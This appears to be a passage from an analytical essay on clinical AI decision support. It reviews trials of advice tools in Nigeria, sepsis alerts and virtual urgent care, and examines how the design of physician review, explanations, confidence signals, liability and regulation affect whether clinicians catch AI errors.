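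The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

The researchers also checked health workers' decisions against laboratory tests. After the model's advice, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that also turned out negative. They didn't detect significantly more cases of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, its recommendations were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly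 better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

A physician's plan isn't always right, and the health workers knew that their own plans would not affect the patient. The physicians had also learned things the health workers had missed. But this applied equally to the plans before and after the advice, so it can't explain why only people who hadn't met the patient thought the revised plans were better.

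When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved but closed little of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. A better history alone would therefore not have made the model's advice as good as a physician's plan.

These results make the Penda findings harder to interpret. In both countries, reviewers preferred notes written with a language model's help, but in Nigeria their preference poorly predicted what a physician in the room thought. The same might not be true at Penda, whose officers have more training than the Nigerian health workers and used a different tool. Nobody has yet checked reviewers' preferences at Penda against the opinion of a physician in the room.

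### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis kills enough hospital patients for a large trial to detect a change in the death rate, and nearly every patient who has it needs treatment quickly. If decision support improves survival anywhere, we might expect to see it in sepsis care.

The best-known early result was discouraging. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. At the threshold the researchers tested, it would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

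A system called TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, did better. In a 2022 study of five hospitals, Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest. All the patients had an alert, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without the system. Clinicians may also respond faster when the signs of sepsis are clear, and such patients may be easier to treat. Saria founded a company that sells the technology.

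A randomised trial in JAMA in 2025 is stronger evidence. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues switched on sepsis alerts in random order across 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals and compared about 60,000 patients. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The software used a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and alertness. The result suggests that even basic decision support can save lives, but it depends on how well the researchers adjusted for changes over time, because part of the trial took place during the Covid-19 pandemic.

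Consistent advice is likely to help in sepsis because most patients need the same first steps. A lower death rate doesn't mean the standard treatment suited everyone. Some patients with a weak heart may do badly with the usual amount of fluid, and a trial could miss this if many more patients benefited from faster care.

### AI and physicians in virtual urgent care

In a 2025 study, Dan Zeltzer and colleagues compared an AI system's first recommendations with physicians' final ones in 461 visits to a virtual clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. The patients had common problems, such as coughs and urinary symptoms, and answered the AI's questions in a chat before speaking to a physician by video. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' in 67%.

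The AI was better at following guidelines and spotting warning signs in the record, while physicians were better at adapting their advice when new information came up during the conversation. The reviewers worked from records, so they could credit a physician with adapting only if the record showed what she had learned. The company that makes the software funded the study, which didn't track whether the patients recovered.

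Other comparisons have favoured physicians. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite one study in which physicians made more practical and cost-effective plans than a conversational AI. In another study they cite, language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did, at a much higher projected cost.

### Measuring whether care fits the patient

Few trials measure whether the plan suited the patient's circumstances and wishes. The closest recent example, from American community clinics, is *EHR-Integrated Social Risk Tool Linked to Improvements in Blood Pressure Control* (Annals of Family Medicine, 2026). It describes software that reminded staff to ask patients about food, housing and transport. For some patients, the software also prompted clinicians ordering a drug to consider whether the patient could afford it and what might stop the patient from taking it.

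After a year, patients' odds of good blood pressure control had improved slightly more in the six clinics with the software than in the 44 without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.19). If 60 of 100 patients would otherwise have had good control, this would raise the number to about 62. Blood sugar control didn't differ significantly. These results are more encouraging than those of the Chicago trial by Weiner's team, in which patients' problems were no more likely to improve. But only six clinics had the software, and this trial did not report how often clinicians changed a plan to suit a patient's circumstances.

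A trial from China shows why such studies need a comparison group. HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) reports on 3,390 patients with chronic kidney disease at 30 primary care centres. Kidney specialists trained the staff at every centre, and some centres also received decision-support software. Diagnosis rates rose by 21.4 percentage points at centres with the software and by 27.9 points at those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the comparison group, the improvement from training might have been attributed to the software.

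Treatment failure, the main outcome in the Penda trial, partly reflects how well a plan fits the patient. A patient who can't afford the prescribed drug may come back with the same symptoms, but so may one who got the right treatment for an illness that is slow to clear. The trial also surveyed 826 patients and found no difference in satisfaction between the groups, but patients may be satisfied because the clinician was friendly, even if they can't follow the plan.

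In a trial, researchers could measure fit more directly by asking patients before the visit what they most want from treatment and what might get in the way. Two weeks later, they would ask whether the patients had started the treatment and were still following it, and if not, why. They could then count how many plans had taken the patient's difficulties into account and how many had led to what the patient wanted. They would count a patient like Joan, who understands her risk and declines a drug, as a success, but not a patient who stops taking a recommended drug because of dizziness and tells nobody.

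Penda's researchers already phoned every patient twice, so adding such questions would have cost little. The trial might also have been large enough. Suppose a fifth of its patients had a circumstance that should change the plan, and half of these got a suitable plan without the tool. With about 930 such patients in each group, the researchers could have detected a rise or fall of about eight percentage points in the share who got a suitable plan. They would need to report the result for these patients separately, because an eight-point change among a fifth of patients would change the average for all 9,347 patients analysed by less than two points.

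## Can the design of oversight protect judgement?

Clinicians who review AI advice catch some of its mistakes and add others. People who want to keep clinicians in charge argue that a better-designed review would get better results. A hospital can choose whether the clinician sees the advice before or after forming a view, what explanation or warning appears with it, and who is responsible for a mistake. Researchers have tested each of these choices, but mostly on written cases and without the pressures of a busy clinic.

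### Who answers first

If Helen's doctor sees the AI's advice to "start medication" before she has thought about the blood pressure reading, she may not look for another explanation. Requiring her to record her own view first might prevent this. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the AI's advice first with having physicians give their own view first. The 70 American physicians in the trial worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

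The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a discussion partner. One group of physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group first answered using their usual reference sources, then pasted their answers into the AI and kept or revised them. Both groups could see a comparison of the AI's answers with their own, including comments on each diagnosis.

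| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the second-opinion group's score before it saw the AI, so some of its later improvement could come from taking another look at the case. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first therefore didn't raise scores, and it may have lowered them on these decisions, which matter most to patients.

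These scores don't show whether the physicians reasoned independently. Suppose an AI is right in 87 of 100 cases. A doctor who copies it every time gets 87 right. So does a doctor who corrects eight of its 13 mistakes but replaces eight of its right answers with wrong ones. Only the second doctor has used her own judgement, but their accuracy is the same. To distinguish them, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong, and this trial included no deliberate errors.

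The AI did make a few accidental errors. One physician noticed that it had described a patient as having a fever at 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is too low to count as one. Other physicians went along with bad suggestions. Those in the second-opinion group committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. After they saw it, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, so answering first didn't prevent them from sometimes switching to a worse answer.

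The order in which the physician and the AI answered also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Although the AI had been told to disregard the physician's answers, Everett and colleagues conclude that they sometimes influenced it. A doctor who asks for this kind of second opinion may get her own idea back and take it as confirmation. Developers could avoid this by having the software analyse the case before it receives her answers and withhold its analysis until she has finished.

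Answering first also takes time. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the second-opinion group spent 92 seconds longer on each case. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that would add about half an hour. If she doesn't have that time, she may type the first diagnosis that comes to mind to reach the AI's advice, and the hospital would still record her answer as independent.

Software can also make suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, as in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Advice at that point could prompt the doctor to ask about Helen's nights while she is still in the room. It could also lead the doctor to stop asking questions early, and the study found a sign of over-reliance.

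### Explanations

A doctor who can see why a system made a recommendation should be better able to notice when the reason is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in 2022 in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 clinicians in 13 American states whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

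The clinicians judged two cases alone, three with an ordinary AI model's predictions, and three with predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of them also saw image-based explanations, which mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced a prediction.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary predictions | 75.9% | 77.4% |
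| Biased predictions | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and explanations restored only about two of them. This gain could be due to chance, although the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Lack of knowledge may have contributed, since AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

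A coloured patch on an X-ray shows which area mattered to the prediction, but not what the model detected there or why that finding suggests pneumonia. Such explanations may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and only to 88.5% when explanations were added.

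Language models can produce written reasons for their advice, which a doctor can compare with what she knows. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The advice was a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. The other two formats brought no clear improvement.

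Spitzer and colleagues' results on wrong advice only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning. The reasoning therefore didn't noticeably help them reject mistakes. Radiologists who saw ranked lists did much worse, giving the wrong top-ranked diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors considering other diagnoses.

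Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the top item on its lists. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this difference, but no significant advantage in another that was limited to cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong. The wrong answers also came from only four to seven cases per format, and some of those errors may have been harder to recognise than others.

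Explanations also take time. The step-by-step versions averaged 189 words, which takes most of a minute to read, and checking them against the patient's record takes longer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to a system more as its advice gets harder to verify. In a hurried clinic, a long explanation may reassure a doctor who only skims it, much as the cited passages seem to have done in the CORA study.

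### Signals of doubt

Doctors who can't check all of an AI's advice need to know which advice to check. Qazi's group tested a warning display designed to show them in the 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

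Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, followed by a percentage and a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's registered plan, three language models, one of them from the same family as ChatGPT, each gave the recommendation a confidence rating. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

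Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives this difference only as an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how well the display worked when the advice was wrong. If scores didn't change on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. That would be roughly half the drop in scores that flawed advice seemed to cause in the group's earlier trial, though that trial had different physicians and a different model. If the display also led physicians to accept sound advice more often, the gain on the cases with flawed advice was smaller.

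The display may work less well in a clinic, where wrong advice should be less common. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a red light | 400 | 80 |
| Right, with a red light | 50 | 90 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 47% |

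A doctor who finds that more than half of the red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them. But if she kept checking them, she would find 80 of the 100 mistakes by checking 170 recommendations instead of 1,000. None of the other measures gives a busy doctor as much benefit for the time she spends.

The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other language models may detect such errors more easily than the ones a model makes on its own. Models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, and all three use the same patient record. If the record leaves out Helen's caring duties and dizziness, all three may be confident in the drug, and the light could be green.

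### Who has to answer for a mistake

Doctors might check an AI's advice more carefully if they expected to take the blame for following it. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested this with 96 physicians in China. Each diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and could revise their own if the two differed.

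A control group received no statement about responsibility. The researchers told a second group that physicians bore full responsibility, and a third that physicians shared it equally with the AI's developers. In the fourth, "dynamic" group, the software raised the question of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Right final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
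| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no difference to physicians' accuracy, which counts against the idea that liability alone makes doctors careful. Equal responsibility may have made them less accurate, but that result could be due to chance. Physicians who received reminders at the moment of disagreement got about one more case in ten right than the control group.

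Physicians in both the equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI more and revised more of their diagnoses, but the equal-responsibility group had the lowest accuracy and the reminder group had the highest. The reminder may have helped physicians choose when to follow the AI. But Liu and Wu don't report how often the AI was right, so we can't tell how many wrong suggestions each group accepted. Each group also had only 24 physicians, who faced no real risk of being sued.

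The paper's results on confidence are harder to accept. It measures the gap between a physician's confidence in a diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and whether the diagnosis was right (1) or wrong (0). The average gap in the reminder group was 0.04, and these physicians got 28% of the cases wrong. If the researchers calculated the gap for each diagnosis, the physicians must have been almost certain of every right answer and had almost no confidence in any wrong one. The researchers may instead have averaged over several cases before calculating the gap, which would hide many individual mistakes.

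A reminder shown when the doctor and the software disagree takes only a few seconds, so it should be easier to keep using in a busy clinic than a long explanation. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could make it less effective over time. It also can't help when the doctor and the software make the same mistake.

### How jurors judge an override

Doctors also have to consider what a court would think. In Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues' *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants read about an invented patient with ovarian cancer. Her doctor consulted the hospital's AI system, then chose a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy, which harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The participants were American adults, who could serve on a jury,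 and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. A sample of the German public gave broadly similar results.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | 1,202 American adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 |

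Participants were hardest on the doctor who rejected standard advice. This matters for individual care because a doctor who fits treatment to an unusual patient will often have to depart from both the guideline and software based on it. American participants judged an unusual dose more favourably when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. The differences were modest, and every average was above the middle of the scale. The study didn't test whether a written reason, such as something the patient had said, would have protected the doctor.

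Studies of radiologists have had similar results. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

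Patients may also doubt a doctor who disagrees with an AI. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an online experiment about lung scans, 48% of participants followed the radiologist's advice when the radiologist was less concerned than the AI. Between 63% and 65% followed it when the radiologist agreed with the AI, was more concerned than the AI or worked alone.

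A short calculation shows how extra blame for overrides could affect a doctor's decisions. Let *q* be the chance, in her judgement, that the advice is wrong, and *H* the harm of a mistake in either direction. Let *L* be the additional legal risk she sees in a mistake made against the AI's advice. Following the advice has an expected cost of *q* × *H*, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × (*H* + *L*). Overriding is the better choice for her when:

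***q* > (*H* + *L*) / (2*H* + *L*)**

Without the extra legal risk of overriding advice, a clinician overrides it when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If that risk weighs as heavily with her as the harm to the patient, she needs to be at least 67% sure that the advice is wrong. If she is between 50% and 67% sure, she gives the patient treatment that she thinks is probably wrong, even though she has reviewed the advice carefully and no display has misled her.

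How doctors use AI can change how jurors judge them. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a study with 282 participants, compared how people judged a radiologist who read a scan once, with the AI's result, and one who read it both before and after seeing the result. Both made the same mistake, but nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors form their own view first, though it doesn't guarantee that they will read the scan carefully the first time.

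### What the rules require

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance, decision-support software stays outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. This condition is meant to ensure that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient. Developers can help by describing in plain language how the program works, what data they used and how they tested it, and by making the program flag missing or unexpected information about the patient.

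Software can meet this condition even if clinicians don't use what it offers. In the British antibiotic experiment, participants rarely opened the AI's explanations. A program could also meet the condition and still miss what matters about Helen. It can alert her doctor to a missing kidney test, but not to missing information about her caring duties if nobody created a field for them.

The agency takes some account of time by continuing to regulate 24-hour cardiovascular predictions, which may leave a doctor little time to review anything. But a doctor with ten minutes to make a routine decision about Helen may have no more time to study the basis of the advice than one handling an emergency.

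European law addresses the clinician's state of mind more directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much.

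Awareness alone is a weak defence, since flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could interpret "support" to include enough time for oversight, but the Act sets no minimum.

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage. The later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which include much diagnostic software.

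### Deadlines and quotas

None of these experiments put physicians under the kind of pressure they face at work. Everett's team told participants to put quality before quantity. Qazi's group gave its participants about 75 minutes for six cases, although its registered plan lists time pressure and financial incentives among the causes of automation bias. The editorial published with the study by Jabbour and colleagues warned that time pressure was likely to make such errors worse.

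Physicians' time limits what the design of oversight can achieve. If a proper check takes ten minutes and a physician has 12 cases an hour, checking six of them leaves no time for the other six. A confidence signal could help her choose which six to check, but if every case came with a better explanation, she would leave most of the explanations unread.

Better signals can't remove the effect of a quota. The coordinator in the earlier example approved more days only when she put the chance of need above 60%. Without a length-of-stay target, her threshold would have been 20%. Suppose she puts a patient's chance at 40%, then sees a red light beside the predicted discharge date and raises her estimate to 55%. The signal has improved her judgement, but her estimate is still below 60%, so she still sends the case to a physician who will probably refuse it.

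Accountability could offset the target if it also applied to wrongful refusals. If *r* is the personal penalty to the coordinator for ending care that a patient needed, the threshold becomes (*m* + *c*) / (*h* + *m* + *r*). With the earlier values and *r* = 5, the threshold falls from 60% to 30%. But the insurer would have to find out which refusals were wrong, including those that nobody appealed. Dropping the target would be simpler and would bring the threshold back to 20%.

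### Is review too weak or badly designed?

Those who think human review is too weak can cite Everett's trial. The researchers built a system specifically for working with physicians, but the physicians who used it scored no higher than the AI alone. In the CORA study, participants would have got more answers right by copying the system than by reviewing it. Some conclude that software should handle certain tasks alone, and that hospitals should spend more on testing it and less on supervising each answer.

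Others reply that review is not hopeless, because its results depend heavily on design. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, an ordinary chat window raised physicians' median score by only two points. Everett's team used the same cases and scoring with a structured partner, and average scores rose by seven to ten points, which the team credits to the design. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may explain part of the difference. Radiologists in Spitzer's study also repeated wrong advice far more often when it came as a ranked list, which suggests that a poor display can greatly increase errors.

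We can work out how good review has to be. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, *k* the share of its mistakes that the clinician corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Review adds *e* × *k* right decisions and removes (1 − *e*) × *f*. It improves on the system alone when:

***e* > *f* / (*k* + *f*)**

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them (*k* = 34%). It was right in 644, and physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those (*f* = 10%). At these rates, review by these physicians would be more accurate than copying the system's answers only if the system were wrong in more than about 24% of decisions, and CORA was wrong in 12.5%.

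This standard gets harder to meet as systems improve. If a system is wrong in only 3% of cases and clinicians correct 60% of its mistakes, their review reduces errors overall only if they spoil fewer than 2% of its right answers. But the error rate varies between patients, so review could be wasteful for most and still essential for some. For people like Helen, whose records lack the decisive facts, the software might be wrong half the time. Clinicians who corrected 34% of its mistakes and spoiled 10% of its right answers would help these patients considerably, provided they asked the questions that reveal those facts.

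The experiment with actors proposed earlier could also test whether redesigning oversight protects judgement, by randomly assigning doctors to ordinary review or a redesigned version. In the redesigned version, the doctor would record her own view while the software analysed the case without seeing what she wrote. She would then see its advice with a confidence signal and, if it disagreed with her view, a reminder of her responsibility. The researchers would also vary the length of the appointment and whether the clinic had a target for finishing on time. Some recommendations would contain mistakes visible in the record, and others would be wrong only because of something the actor would reveal if asked.

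The researchers could score the software's plan for each visit and compare it with the doctor's final plan. To detect a rise from 34% to 50% in the share of mistakes that doctors corrected, they would need at least 145 visits with wrong advice in each group. They would also have to count how many correct recommendations the doctors made worse, because a design that made doctors distrust all the software's advice would look good if only corrected mistakes were counted.

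If doctors who had plenty of time and used the redesigned review still did worse than the software alone, even for patients with unusual circumstances, the case for human review would be much weaker. If they did better only for those patients, hospitals would need a way to identify such patients, perhaps by asking everyone a few questions before the software gave advice. If the redesigned review worked in 20-minute appointments but failed in 10-minute ones, hospitals would have to give doctors more time or stop relying on them to catch the software's mistakes.
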